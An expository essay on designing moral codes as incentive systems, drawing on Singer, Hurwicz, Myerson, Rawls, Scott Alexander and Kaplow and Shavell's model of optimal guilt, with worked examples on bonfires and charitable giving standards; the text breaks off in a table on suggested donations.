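# Moral codes and incentives: designing rules people will follow, and acting under the rules there are

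## Designing a moral code and acting under one

A moral code is a set of rules about right and wrong that a group could teach its members and enforce through conscience and the opinions of others. People who break a rule tend to feel guilty and attract blame, while people who make sacrifices to keep one may feel proud or win praise. Philosophers have mostly asked which rules a code ought to contain. Economists and legal scholars study how rewards and penalties change what people do. Some of their methods also apply to moral rules, because guilt and praise work as penalties and rewards.

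A woman can believe that affluent people, herself included, should give away half their income, and also expect that nearly everyone would ignore a moral rule demanding it, without contradicting herself. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more than custom requires. He granted that where a wealthy man who gives 5 percent counts as most generous, a proposal to give half will sound "absurdly unrealistic". He also reported a worry he found in Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson that if a code goes too far beyond what ordinary people can manage, they may stop complying with any of it. People told that they must both refrain from murder and give away everything they do not need would then do neither. Singer thought a general breakdown unlikely, but added that even if the worry is sound, it bears only on what we should require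 from others, not on what we ourselves ought to do.

That remark separates two questions. The design question is which moral rules a society should try to establish, given how people will respond to them. The conduct question is how one person should act, given the moral rules that exist around her. The woman in the example might campaign for a rule of 10 percent and still give half herself. If she treated these as one question, she might conclude from the rule's unpopularity that she owes no more than people usually give, or from her own duty that society should blame everyone who falls short of it. Some moral theories do link the two answers, but an argument is needed to justify the link.

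### Sanctions, acceptance and compliance

The word "morality" has two uses that can be confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive use, for a code that some group or person actually puts forward, from a normative use, for the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An anthropologist can fully describe a group's code without taking a view on how she should behave, whereas anyone who accepts a normative account is committed to calling some behaviour immoral, perhaps including her own. Here, "moral code" means a possible code of the descriptive kind, whether or not it is also the correct one.

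A code works through sanctions, meaning any penalty or reward attached to an act. Internal sanctions are guilt and pride. Social sanctions are blame, praise and exclusion, which other people must deliver. Legal sanctions are fines and prison, and they belong to law, which has written rules and officials who interpret the rules and apply the penalties.

Internal sanctions depend on internalisation, which means coming to hold a rule as one's own, so that breaking it brings guilt even when nobody sees. A person can therefore comply with a rule, doing what it says for whatever reason, without accepting it, which means believing in it and being moved by it. The reverse is also possible. A man who gives a tenth of his salary because his colleagues compare receipts complies with a rule he may not accept. His neighbour believes in giving a tenth but gives 2 percent, and feels bad about it every December.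 The first man would rank higher if judged by donations alone, though he is the one likely to stop when he changes jobs.

### Incentive compatibility

The idea that rules should allow for people's motives is old. Bowles (2014), in *Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design*, traces it through David Hume's maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave, and through Jeremy Bentham's principle of making it each man's interest to do his duty. Hume thought his maxim false in fact but sound in politics. The modern theory, mechanism design, starts with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added the concept of incentive compatibility. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives the example of farmers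 who must share the cost of an irrigation system. If each farmer's bill rises with the benefit he reports, each has a reason to understate his benefit.

Hurwicz's condition, as the Academy states it, was that telling the truth had to be each person's best move whatever the others did. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses a weaker condition. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest about what they privately know and to obey where others cannot easily watch, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone.

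In Myerson's example, a seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only his or her own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller and the buyer is honest.

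| Seller reports | Buyer's value is $20 | Buyer's value is $100 | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (true) | sells at $10 | sells at $50 | $30 |
| $80 (false) | no sale | sells at $90 | $45 |

Lying pays $15 more on average, so the plan is not incentive compatible. The buyer faces the same temptation in reverse. Myerson shows that the mediator can restore honesty by changing the terms, but then some sales that would have helped both traders fall through. In the best plan of this symmetrical type, this happens one time in six when one trader is eager and the other is not, or one time in twelve overall.

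If the seller has learned to think such lies wrong, and would pay $20 to be rid of the guilt, a lie is worth $25 to him and the truth $30. If the buyer has the same conscience, the simple split-the-difference plan works and no sales are lost. Any guilt worth more than $15 would be enough. A moral rule is incentive-compatible when following it is each person's best choice, counting guilt, pride, blame and praise, if others follow it too. This is a strong condition because it must hold for every person. A seller whose guilt is worth only $5 will still lie, so a code that relies on conscience has to make him feel more guilt or include some other sanction for him.

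Counting these feelings also changes what a designer can design. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz 2007) treats preferences as given, along with a society's resources and technology, and reformers can change only the permitted moves and their consequences. Moral teaching, however, aims to change the preferences themselves. Bowles contrasts the tradition of rules for knaves with Aristotle's older one, in which the legislator makes citizens good by forming their habits. A moral code is closer to Aristotle's project. Bowles also warns that a money incentive can weaken the civic motive it was supposed to reinforce. If he is right, a designer cannot work out the combined effect of guilt, blame and fines by adding up their separate effects.

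The condition "if others follow it too" matters as much. Hurwicz denied that an equilibrium enforces itself, since people can also make moves that the rules forbid. A normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else has stopped. One mechanism can also have several equilibria, as the Academy notes, and people may settle into a bad one. So a society that doesn't follow a moral rule may be unable to adopt it, even if the rule would be stable once adopted.

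Enforcement also raises the question of who will watch the enforcers. Hurwicz's answer relied partly on people he called intervenors, who have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or public respect to discourage it in those below them. He thought such people were rare but did exist. He also thought that voters who can dismiss a corrupt official may produce the same result out of self-interest.

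### Rawls on practices and the acts within them

Mechanism design concerns the choice of rules and has little to offer the person who must act under them. *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), by the philosopher John Rawls, is the standard starting point for thinking about how to act under rules. It argues that justifying a practice differs from justifying an act that falls under it. By a practice Rawls meant an activity whose rules define its offices, moves and penalties, as the rules of a trial or a game do. He wanted to defend utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, against the charge that it gives the wrong answers about punishment and promises.

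Rawls imagines a son asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and the court found him guilty. When the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father says it is to protect good people from bad ones. The first answer is a judge's, based on what J did, and the second is a legislator's, based on the results of having jails. On Rawls's account, philosophers who held that punishment must fit guilt were describing the judge's office, and those who held that it must do some good were describing the legislator's.

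The harder test came from E. F. Carritt, who objected that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if a cruel crime were spreading, nobody could catch the criminals, and everyone would believe the man guilty. Rawls replied by asking who has the authority to do this, and under what rule. He described an institution, "telishment", in which senior judges, consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators, may have an innocent person convicted if a wave of similar offences is under way and they think it best for society. It is unclear who would check these officials. Citizens would not know whether a convict was guilty, and would wonder if they were next. Penalties also work somewhat like prices, because people can know them before deciding what to do. Penalties for the innocent resemble prices that change at random and that the buyer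 learns only after agreeing to buy. A single hanging may therefore look useful on paper even though a standing power to order such hangings does not.

The argument is persuasive, but it depends on predictions. Rawls concluded only that a utilitarian justification of telishment is "most unlikely", and the notes for an MIT OpenCourseWare ethics course leave students with the question of whether utilitarian reasons would definitely exclude it. A society with docile citizens and unusually careful officials might be an exception. The example still shows that anyone who proposes a rule has to defend it together with the powers it gives people and the reactions it will provoke.

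Promises raise the opposite difficulty, since utilitarianism seems to make them too weak. If a promise binds only when keeping it does the most good, it hardly binds. Some defenders had answered that every broken promise damages the practice of promising. W. D. Ross objected that one breach does little damage, and that the answer fails for a promise nobody else knows about, such as one a son makes to his dying father about the estate, though we still think the son is bound. Rawls agreed with the objection but drew a different lesson from it. The point of promising is to give up the freedom to decide later on the merits, so that other people can make plans. A practice that excused people whenever breaking a promise seemed best on the whole would defeat that purpose. The recognised excuses can include extremely severe consequences, but they don't include a general appeal to what would be best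 on the whole. Similarly, a batter may argue that baseball should allow four strikes, but during a game under the current rules he can't claim a fourth strike on the ground that it would be best on the whole.

Rawls thought philosophers had missed this because they pictured all rules as summaries of how earlier cases came out, which anyone may set aside when a case looks unusual. But the rules of a practice come before the acts they govern. A person can run and slide anywhere, but can steal a base only in a game of baseball. The thought behind the essay is much older. In a 1712 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, George Berkeley held that we frame a rule for the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

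This carries over less than one might expect to the woman who thinks she should give half. The question of what rule to design is recognisably the legislator's, but the question of how she should act is wider than the judge's. Sending money to a relief fund is not a move in any practice, and she could do it whether or not a rule about giving existed. In his last footnote, Rawls said that practices define relatively few of the actions of the moral life, and that his account suits legal and law-like arguments better than complex moral ones. He also rejected the conservative reading, that people are justified as long as they follow their society's practices. He wrote that one may be as radical as one likes, provided that the target is the practice, but he did not say how the radical should act until the practice changes.

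### Alexander on goodness, morality and law

Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) covers ground that Rawls left out. In it, the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander tries to explain why paying to remove one's carbon emissions seems acceptable and paying to offset a murder does not. He uses "axiology" to mean the study of what is good, which compares states of the world. Morality concerns the right thing to do, and law is what police and courts enforce. He treats the three as different compromises between goodness, implementation (whether the people who must apply a standard can do so) and coordination (whether members of a community can share it and trust one another to keep it).

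One of his examples is charity. The world would be better if a well-off person gave away everything, but he proposes a moral rule of giving 10 percent, because a clear and practical figure fits human motivation and gets people to give. The law punishes nobody for giving nothing. In another example, a rule against sex with anyone too immature to consent is a good moral rule but a dangerous legal one, since it would let police and judges break up any relationship they disliked and excuse any they favoured. Legislators set a fixed age instead, knowing that it will misjudge some cases near the line. The same concern about official discretion counted against telishment.

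The consequences of a breach accumulate from axiology to morality to law. Someone who fails to do good leaves the world worse than it might have been. Breaking a moral rule adds guilt and the risk of ostracism, and breaking a law adds jail. Alexander thinks that in a healthy society people should satisfy the law first, then morality, and then use whatever energy remains to improve the world, though he would break a promise to a friend if doing so would cure cancer.

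Alexander calls the scheme hand-wavy, and it does have gaps. It explains morality as a rule-utilitarian would, by what shared rules achieve, and someone who thinks promises bind for other reasons would not recognise the description. It also relies heavily on the existing code. Alexander says that eating meat breaks no moral rule, since nobody expects abstinence, but concedes that a meat-eater may be obstructing activists who are trying to establish one. Most important here, he admits that his definition of morality "elides a complicated distinction between individual conscience and social pressure". The woman who gives 40 percent and feels she has failed is judged by her own conscience and not by anyone around her, while the man whose colleagues compare receipts is under social pressure and perhaps no other. A designer would need different means to influence each of them, and they would behave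 differently in private.

### The claim about majority feeling

Alexander and Hurwicz both mention the American prohibition of alcohol, which the authorities never managed to enforce effectively. Hurwicz concluded more generally that whether a society can implement a set of rules depends partly on its members' preferences and values. The parallel claim about morality is that a code may fail to take hold if it is far from majority feeling, meaning what most people in a group feel to be right or wrong, as distinct from what they think others feel. But the feelings that block a rule may exist partly because the rule is absent. Singer argued, in reply to Sidgwick and Urmson, that what people are likely to do depends greatly on what those around them do and expect. In a society which held that nobody should have more than enough while others lack necessities, he said, a rule of giving half might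 seem too modest.

The claim is also ambiguous, because a rule can fail to take hold in at least three ways. First, people may never adopt it. Parents do not teach the half-income rule, nobody feels guilty for breaking it, and it remains a proposal in philosophy journals. Second, people may profess the rule without following it. Schools and sermons endorse giving half, and most people say they agree, but donations do not change. Third, people may follow the rule only under heavy sanctions. They give the money because neighbours inspect their accounts or because the state will fine them, and they stop when the inspections stop. They would be complying with the rule without accepting it, and somebody would have to bear the cost of the inspections.

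Evidence of one of these failures is often not evidence of the others. A survey in which most people reject the rule counts against its adoption but doesn't show how they would behave under pressure. In a village where everyone watches everyone, people may donate a lot even if nobody believes in the rule.

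## How much guilt a moral code should instil

A society that relies on guilt can spend less on inspectors, but parents and teachers have to instil the guilt, and people who break the rule anyway feel worse. In *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior* (2007), Kaplow and Shavell asked how a planner who wanted to maximise social welfare would attach guilt, and its pleasant counterpart, to acts. They treated this as a problem of setting incentives, much like setting a tax. In the longer working paper behind the article, *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments* (2001), they wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt to solve the problem formally.

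### The model

A person can either commit some act or refrain. Acting gives her utility u, which is what she gets from the act itself, and does harm h to other people. Refraining gives her nothing and harms nobody. The model also covers good deeds, since one can label failing to help as the act and helping as refraining. If she has learned to feel guilty about the act, she suffers g when she commits it. If she has learned to take pride in refraining, which Kaplow and Shavell call virtue, she gains v when she refrains. She therefore compares u − g with v, and acts only if

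u > g + v

Guilt and virtue affect a person's choice in the same way. If a lie is worth 5 to her, she will not tell it when guilt and virtue add up to 5 or more, however that total is split between them.

If moral teaching had no limits, the planner could attach enough guilt to every harmful act to prevent it. Kaplow and Shavell add three constraints. First, instilling a feeling takes time and effort, and each further unit takes at least as much as the one before. Second, people have a limited capacity for moral feeling because they grow numb to what they feel often. Averaged over the situations they meet, their feelings of guilt and virtue cannot exceed the limits G and V, respectively. Third, the feelings attach to whole groups of acts. Parents can teach a child to feel guilty about lying, but they can't teach her a separate amount of guilt for every lie she might tell.

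The fixed cap on feeling is a simplification. Kaplow and Shavell sketch an alternative in which the force of the guilt attached to an act equals the amount taught divided by 1 + G, where G now stands for all the guilt people experience. If G is 1, guilt taught at a level of 8 has a force of 4. A code that makes people feel guilty about many things they will do anyway therefore weakens the guilt attached to other acts.

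The planner maximises the gains people get from their acts, minus the harm to others, minus the guilt they feel, plus the virtue they feel, minus the cost of teaching. For one group of acts that makes up a share p of all situations, this is

W = p × [Pr(u > g + v) × E(u − h − g | u > g + v) + Pr(u ≤ g + v) × v] − a(g) − b(v)

Here Pr is a probability, E is the average over the cases in which people act, and a(g) and b(v) are the costs of instilling guilt and virtue. Total welfare is the sum over all groups. Only people who act feel guilt, and only people who refrain feel virtue. The teaching costs do not depend on p, because parents teach a rule once, before anyone knows how often the child will need it. A rule for situations that rarely arise may therefore not be worth teaching.

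The formula counts guilt as a loss, even when the person who feels it has done wrong. Kaplow and Shavell allow readers who care about more than welfare to include violations of rights in h. A reader who thinks it good in itself that wrongdoers suffer would also have to change the sign on g, and would want more guilt than Kaplow and Shavell do.

### A worked example

The following example shows how the parts fit together. It is not Kaplow and Shavell's own, and its numbers are invented. Residents of a town can burn their garden waste or cart it away. Burning is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 10 to a resident, and the smoke always does 6 worth of harm to the neighbours. Ideally, people would burn only when it is worth more than 6 to them. The town can use guilt but not virtue, and the table leaves out the effort of teaching.

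| Policy | Share who burn | Gains minus smoke | Guilt felt | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt | 100% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Guilt of 4 | 60% | 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Guilt of 6 | 40% | 0.8 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Guilt of 8 | 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1 |
| Guilt of 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 6 | 40% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Guilt equal to the harm leads people to behave exactly as they should, but leaves the town worse off than no guilt at all. The 40 percent who still burn have good reason to, but each of them suffers 6 units of guilt, and this outweighs the benefit of fewer fires. A tax of 6 leads to the same fires without that loss, because the town can spend the money. Economists call a tax equal to the harm a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Legal fines share this advantage over guilt, as long as they are cheap to collect.

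The best level of guilt is 10, which stops everyone from burning, including the people who ought to burn. A small amount of guilt leaves the town worse off than none. Each unit added from zero stops one resident in ten from burning, which spares the neighbours 0.6 on average, but nearly everyone else still burns and feels the extra guilt, an average loss close to 1 per unit. As guilt rises, each further unit still stops another tenth of the residents, and fewer are left to suffer it. Further increases start to help once guilt passes 4, but the town does better than it did without guilt only when the level is above 8. A reformer who raised guilt a little at a time and watched the results might well give up before reaching that point.

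The conclusion can reverse if teaching guilt itself lowers welfare. Before teaching is counted, guilt of 10 improves welfare by 1 compared with no guilt. If instilling each unit lowers welfare by more than 0.1, instilling all 10 lowers it by more than 1, and the town should instil none. As long as every unit lowers welfare by the same amount, no level between 0 and 10 is best.

### When teaching costs depend on existing feeling

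Kaplow and Shavell allow instilling guilt to reduce welfare more for some groups of acts than for others, but they do not connect this difference to what people already feel. The following extension, which is not theirs, adds that connection. Let d, on a scale from 0 to 10, measure how far a rule against bonfires is from what people in the town already feel, and let instilling each unit of guilt reduce welfare by 0.02 × d. At d = 4, instilling 10 units, enough to stop everyone, gives welfare of −0.8, which is better than the −1 the town gets without guilt. At d = 6, the same guilt gives −1.2, so the town does better with none. The best policy switches at d = 5 from enough guilt to stop everyone to none.

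This gives one possible reason why a code far from majority feeling might be a bad choice. The planner could teach it successfully but would decline to, because the burden of teaching it would outweigh the benefit. This is a different problem from people refusing to adopt a code, or professing it and ignoring it. The extension treats d as fixed. If teaching one generation brings the next generation's feelings closer to the rule, a planner who looks further ahead might accept a loss at first.

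The sudden switch is possible but not inevitable. Kaplow and Shavell note in the working paper that as more people fail to respond, the best level of guilt can drop from a positive amount straight to zero. In an example in the appendix to the 2007 article, the utility of the act runs from −1 to 1, with values near zero the most common, the average harm is 1, and the situation makes up a tenth of all situations. When guilt has a unit cost of 0.0375, the best level is 0.5. Under the same assumptions, the best level falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the unit cost rises from 0 to 0.05. The two cases differ in how many people are strongly tempted. In the bonfire town, each further unit of guilt stops as many residents as the last, so the planner does better to keep adding guilt until no more residents can be deterred. Where strong temptation is rare, each further unit stops fewer people than the last,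 so the planner does better to leave the last few undeterred.

### Leniency, harshness and the purpose of guilt

Kaplow and Shavell's most basic result is that the planner uses moral feelings chiefly to control externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the one who acts. If every act in a group does more good than harm whenever people choose it, guilt can only prevent good acts or make people miserable about them. The result fits actual moral codes, which prominently forbid lying, stealing and violence.

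The result fits less well with the guilt people feel about overeating or failing to save, which mainly hurts themselves. Kaplow and Shavell answer that a person with poor self-control resembles two people, a present self who overeats and a future self who suffers for it, so the harm is an externality. This is reasonable for overeating, but almost any private vice can count as a harm to one's later self, and if all such harms count, it is hard to name a moral rule that would contradict the result.

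The best moral incentive can also be lower or higher than the harm. The appendix example is lenient, setting guilt at half the average harm. One act in eight goes ahead despite the guilt, and most of these acts do more harm than good. Leniency can still be right because guilt takes resources to teach, hurts those who feel it, and uses up a limited capacity. Harshness can be right because the threat of more guilt may deter enough people that fewer end up feeling it. In the bonfire town, the total guilt felt begins to fall once the guilt for lighting a fire passes 5. The harsh rule then prevents some fires that were worth lighting, but that loss is smaller than the guilt it avoids.

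So a rule may be well designed even if people justifiably complain that offenders feel too guilty about some harmless instance of the forbidden act, or too little guilt about some harm. To judge the rule, one would need to know how many people the guilt deters and how many do the act anyway and feel guilty.

### Guilt for common rules, virtue for rare sacrifice

Guilt and virtue influence choices equally, but people who break the rule feel the guilt, while people who follow it feel the virtue. Suppose the town wants 90 percent of residents to stop burning. It can teach guilt of 9, which the remaining 10 percent will feel, or virtue of 9, which the 90 percent will feel. If it can only hope to persuade 10 percent, a level of 1 is enough for either, but now 90 percent will feel the guilt or 10 percent the virtue.

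| Share who refrain | Average guilt felt, if the town uses guilt | Average virtue felt, if it uses virtue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

People can feel only so much guilt and only so much virtue, so the planner does best to rely on whichever feeling will seldom arise. Guilt suits rules that most people will keep, and virtue suits acts that few people will perform. Kaplow and Shavell find this pattern in ordinary morality. People who jump a queue or attack someone without provocation tend to feel guilty, while the majority who wait their turn don't feel proud of it. Someone who rescues a stranger at great risk feels pride and attracts praise, and those who would not have dared feel little guilt. A person who keeps his temper under severe provocation may also feel proud, which Kaplow and Shavell's working paper cites as support for the theory, since most people in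 his position would lose it.

Because virtue is pleasant, teaching it can raise welfare by more than the benefit of better behaviour. In the bonfire town, virtue of 10 would stop every fire and give each resident 10 units of pride for not lighting one. Welfare before teaching costs would be 10, far above what even the tax achieves. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that a planner might therefore want to teach virtue for everything, and joke about a world in which everyone feels "incredibly virtuous" for not cutting in line, but they think the limits on virtue are too tight for this. Parents find even minor moral lessons hard to teach, and would hardly teach one just so their children could enjoy feeling good.

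The match with ordinary morality is suggestive, but other explanations could produce it. Kaplow and Shavell mention that virtue may be harder to instil than guilt, or that people may have less capacity for it, so that codes use less of it everywhere. Separating these explanations would require a rule that few people kept at first and most kept later. On their theory, pride in keeping the rule should fade and guilt at breaking it should grow.

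### Why moral codes consist of broad rules

If parents could tailor guilt to each act, the bonfire town could attach it only to fires worth less than 6 to the person lighting them. Those fires would stop, the others would go ahead without guilt, and welfare would be 0.8, the same as under the tax. Under the best broad rule, welfare is 0, because guilt is not tailored to each fire. For the same reason, people feel guilty about a lie that did some good. The best level of guilt for lies in general does not determine whether a person should tell such a lie, which is the conduct question.

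Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons for accepting broad moral rules that misfire in some cases. People perceive the world in categories, and a rule that depends on many details requires information they may lack. Guilt also has to come more or less automatically, because people who had to assess the circumstances carefully first would often do so in their own favour and feel none. Most moral teaching happens in childhood, and one lesson about lying takes less effort than thousands about particular lies. A single kind of lie might come up too rarely to justify its own lesson, though lying in general is common. Parents can still teach an exception where a rule misfires badly and often, as they do for self-defence.

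The same reasons count against replacing the whole code with one command to do the most good. Kaplow and Shavell treat the Golden Rule as such a command, one that attaches guilt to every undesirable act and feelings of virtue to every desirable one. A small child could not follow it, adults would find the calculations laborious, and both would miscalculate in their own favor. Even people who understood it perfectly would often fail to follow it. If each failure brought strong guilt, they would use up their capacity for guilt on minor lapses and have little left to keep them from doing serious harm. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the rule is useful alongside narrower ones, because it covers cases the others miss, but that only modest feelings should be attached to it.

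Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2020), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Persuasion*, explain broad rules differently, by asking when people will obey a command given without reasons. They distinguish narratives, which are arguments or stories that change what people believe about the effects of an act, from imperatives, which are commands of the form "thou shalt not". Their model has a speaker, such as a parent or preacher, who knows how much an act would benefit others, and a listener who does not. Both care about other people, but the speaker wants the listener to act in more cases than the listener would choose to.

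Suppose the benefit of helping is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The listener helps only if he expects it to exceed 0.7, while the speaker wants him to help whenever it exceeds 0.5. If she says nothing, he expects 0.5 and does nothing. If she tells him the facts, he helps when the benefit is above 0.7, in 30 percent of cases, or fewer if he sometimes misunderstands her. If she just says "help" whenever the benefit is above 0.5, he can work out that the benefit in those cases averages 0.75, so he helps in all of them, which is 50 percent of cases. Had he known the facts, he would have refused when the benefit was between 0.5 and 0.7. The command works because it doesn't distinguish these cases from those with larger benefits. A finer rule would let him tell them apart and refuse.

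He obeys only because he trusts her judgment and knows that her aims are not too far from his. If a more zealous preacher says "help" whenever the benefit is above 0.3, the expected benefit when she says it is only 0.65. That is below his threshold, so he ignores her and she has to fall back on giving reasons. In general, a listener obeys a command only if the average benefit in the cases where the speaker would issue it exceeds his threshold.

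An earlier version, *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning* (2019), uses this condition to explain why parents and religious texts issue commands while politicians usually have to argue. It also gives the standard example of the harm a rigid rule can do, which is Immanuel Kant's ban on lying even to a murderer looking for one's friend. A listener who has useful information of his own can combine it with what the speaker knows if she gives him a reason, but not if she gives him a command. Bénabou and colleagues therefore find that commands are most common when the speaker's and listener's aims are moderately aligned. If their aims are very different, he will not obey her, and if their aims coincide, she may as well explain and let him decide. Speakers can also combine the methods, as in a fable that shows a liar suffering for his lies and ends with a rule against lying.

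This theory also explains why people may not look for exceptions even when they suspect that some exist. Someone who asks whether a rule really applies today may seem to be looking for a way out. If seeming that way would damage his self-image or reputation enough, he follows the rule without asking. This makes people less likely to excuse themselves from good rules, but also less likely to criticize bad ones.

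Some experimental evidence suggests that both kinds of message work. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2026), in *Moral Narratives and Social Norms*, cite a 2014 experiment in which Dal Bó and Dal Bó found that appeals to consequences and appeals to duty each raised contributions to a shared fund. They also cite a 2022 study by Hillenbrand and Verrina, in which arguments for giving to charity increased donations, especially from more selfish people, while arguments against giving did not reduce the total. Neither study tested whether broad commands work better than narrow ones, or whether people stop listening to a speaker who asks too much.

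### Objections and replies

Parents, churches, schools and governments all teach guilt, each with its own aims, and no planner designs the moral code that results. A family may neglect to teach guilt about conduct that harms only strangers and leaves the family's reputation intact. Kaplow and Shavell raise this problem themselves, and they also point out that because all these teachers draw on people's limited capacity for guilt, each may use too much of it, as fishing fleets do with a shared stock. A church that teaches intense guilt about diet, for example, could leave its members less responsive to guilt about cheating on taxes.

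Kaplow and Shavell argue that private and public aims often overlap. Children who learn not to lie to their siblings carry the habit into later life, and parents have a selfish reason to raise honest children, because people prefer to deal with them. This argument works well for lying and stealing among people who know each other, but is much weaker for harms spread thinly over strangers, where nobody learns who was responsible. In a companion paper on moral theory, *Human Nature and the Best Consequentialist Moral System* (2002), Kaplow and Shavell claim only "some correspondence" between their results and actual moral codes.

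The quantities in the model are also very hard to measure. Kaplow and Shavell admit that their assumptions about teaching costs and emotional capacity are "not grounded in firm knowledge", and they call it premature to recommend reforms. In the bonfire example, the town should instil enough guilt to stop everyone at a unit cost of 0.09 and none at 0.11, but nobody can measure the cost of guilt that precisely. Because the best code depends on these unknown costs, the theory can also be made to fit most differences between cultures after the fact, so those differences are poor evidence for it. Kaplow and Shavell reply that their main results would survive many changes in the assumptions. That is plausible for the general warning that more guilt is not always better, but it does not help anyone decide how much guilt to teach about a particular act.

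People also differ in how much guilt they can feel. Suppose half the residents of the town feel none, whatever their parents do. Guilt of 10 then stops only the other half, welfare rises from −1 to −0.5, and the teaching is worthwhile only if instilling each unit of guilt lowers welfare by less than 0.05. The half who feel guilt give up their own fires but still breathe the others' smoke. Kaplow and Shavell say that such differences would not greatly alter the nature of their conclusions. That is right for total welfare, but their measure leaves out how the burden is shared, and a code enforced by guilt puts much of the burden on the people who can feel it. Blame might deter some of the others, provided that they care what people think of them.

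A deeper objection is that decent people keep promises because they think they should, not to escape a bad feeling. Kaplow and Shavell answer that it is enough if people behave as though they were avoiding guilt. On this reading, g measures how much a person would give up rather than do wrong. The predictions about behaviour still hold, but the welfare calculation may not. If g only describes how strongly people hold to a rule, those who break it may not suffer that much, and the planner has no reason to subtract it. Without that subtraction, guilt of 6 in the bonfire town would do as well as the tax, and the argument for stopping every fire would no longer hold. The case for leniency or harshness therefore depends on how bad people actually feel after breaking a rule, which cannot be inferred from their choices beforehand.

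## How much a moral code should ask of people

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a person either commits an act or refrains. But much of what a moral code requires is a matter of degree, such as giving money to the poor or eating less meat, so a society also has to decide how much is enough. Philosophers use the term "demandingness" for how much a code requires people to give up. A code can require too little, but it can also require too much, if people end up doing less than they would have done under an easier rule. Whether this happens depends largely on what people do when they fall short.

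### The bar as a price

In another essay from 2017, Alexander responded to activists who hold that nobody alive is morally acceptable, since even vegetarians eat cheese and even people who cycle to work use electricity from coal. He agrees that nobody is perfect, but thinks "good person" normally means something less. Such a person may feel good about herself instead of guilty, and deserves praise instead of punishment. He doubts that any objective fact determines how much she must do to earn this, so he treats it as a problem of social engineering, in which society offers the status of good person as a reward and chooses what to ask in return.

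Alexander compares this to setting sales targets. A salesman told to sell a billion vacuum cleaners will not try harder, because he will fail whatever he does. A target of 10 percent more than last year, with a bonus attached, gives him a reason to try harder. Alexander suggests that an economist might see society as a monopolist that sells moral respectability, which costs nothing to produce, and takes payment in effort. If the price is too low, people make less effort than they would have been willing to, and if it is too high, nobody buys. He says he has no idea how to work out the right price, and that this is only a metaphor.

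His main evidence is his own experience. When he was younger, he thought he was a bad person for giving so little to charity, but that if he gave more, he would still be a bad person for not giving even more. He kept giving the same small amount. Then he met a group of people who had all agreed to give 10 percent of their income. They thought that anyone who did so should feel proud, and they encouraged people who gave less to give more. He immediately pledged 10 percent, which was much more than he had been giving.

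### A worked example

Suppose people differ in the maximum share of their income they are willing to give, and these maximums are spread evenly from nothing to 20 percent. Those willing to meet the standard give exactly that much, and the rest give nothing. At a standard of 5 percent, three quarters of people meet it and average giving is 3.75 percent of income. At 10 percent, half meet it and the average is 5 percent. At 18 percent, only one person in ten meets it and the average falls to 1.8 percent.

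The best single standard is 10 percent, which half of people meet. Raising it slightly would collect a little more from those who still met it but lose the whole gift of everyone it drove away, and at 10 percent these two effects cancel out. If society could ask each person for exactly as much as she was willing to give, the average gift would be 10 percent, twice the average under the best single standard.

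These results change if people who fall short still give what they can bear.

| Standard | Share who meet it | Average giving if the rest give nothing | If half of the rest give what they can | If all of the rest give what they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 3.75% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| 18% | 10% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |

In the last column, a higher standard never reduces giving. If half of those who fall short give up, the best standard is about 13 percent. The case for a low standard therefore depends on how people respond to falling short.

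The case against a very low standard depends on a different assumption, that people willing to give more stop once they have met it. If they instead gave as much as they were willing to, a lower standard would always be better. A standard of 5 percent would then produce average giving of 9.4 percent, even if everyone who fell short gave nothing.

Guilt may also be a reason to keep the standard low, even when raising it would not reduce giving. In the last column, raising the standard from 18 to 20 percent increases average giving by only 0.1 percentage points, and no one meets the higher standard. If people who fall short feel guilty, and guilt counts as a loss, as it does for Kaplow and Shavell, the extra giving may not justify the guilt.

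### Experiments on suggested donations

Fundraisers set a modest bar when they suggest an amount. Edwards and List (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of why Suggestions Work in Charitable Fundraising*, studied a telephone appeal to 9,487 recent graduates of an American university. The callers asked some graduates for $20 and named no figure to others. Asking for $20 raised the share who gave from 3.01 to 4.47 percent, but it reduced the average gift from $23.92 to $19.35, and far fewer donors gave more than $20. This supports Alexander's claim that a low bar wastes some willingness to give, although here the extra donors made up for the smaller gifts. The university raised slightly more per graduate with the suggestion, a difference that could be due to chance.

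Higher suggestions have the opposite effects. In an experiment by Adena, Huck and Rasul, described in J-PAL's *The Use of Nonbinding Contribution Suggestions for a Charitable Fundraising Scheme*, the Bavarian State Opera wrote to 19,500 customers asking them to support a music project for disadvantaged children.

| Suggested gift | Share who gave | Average gift |
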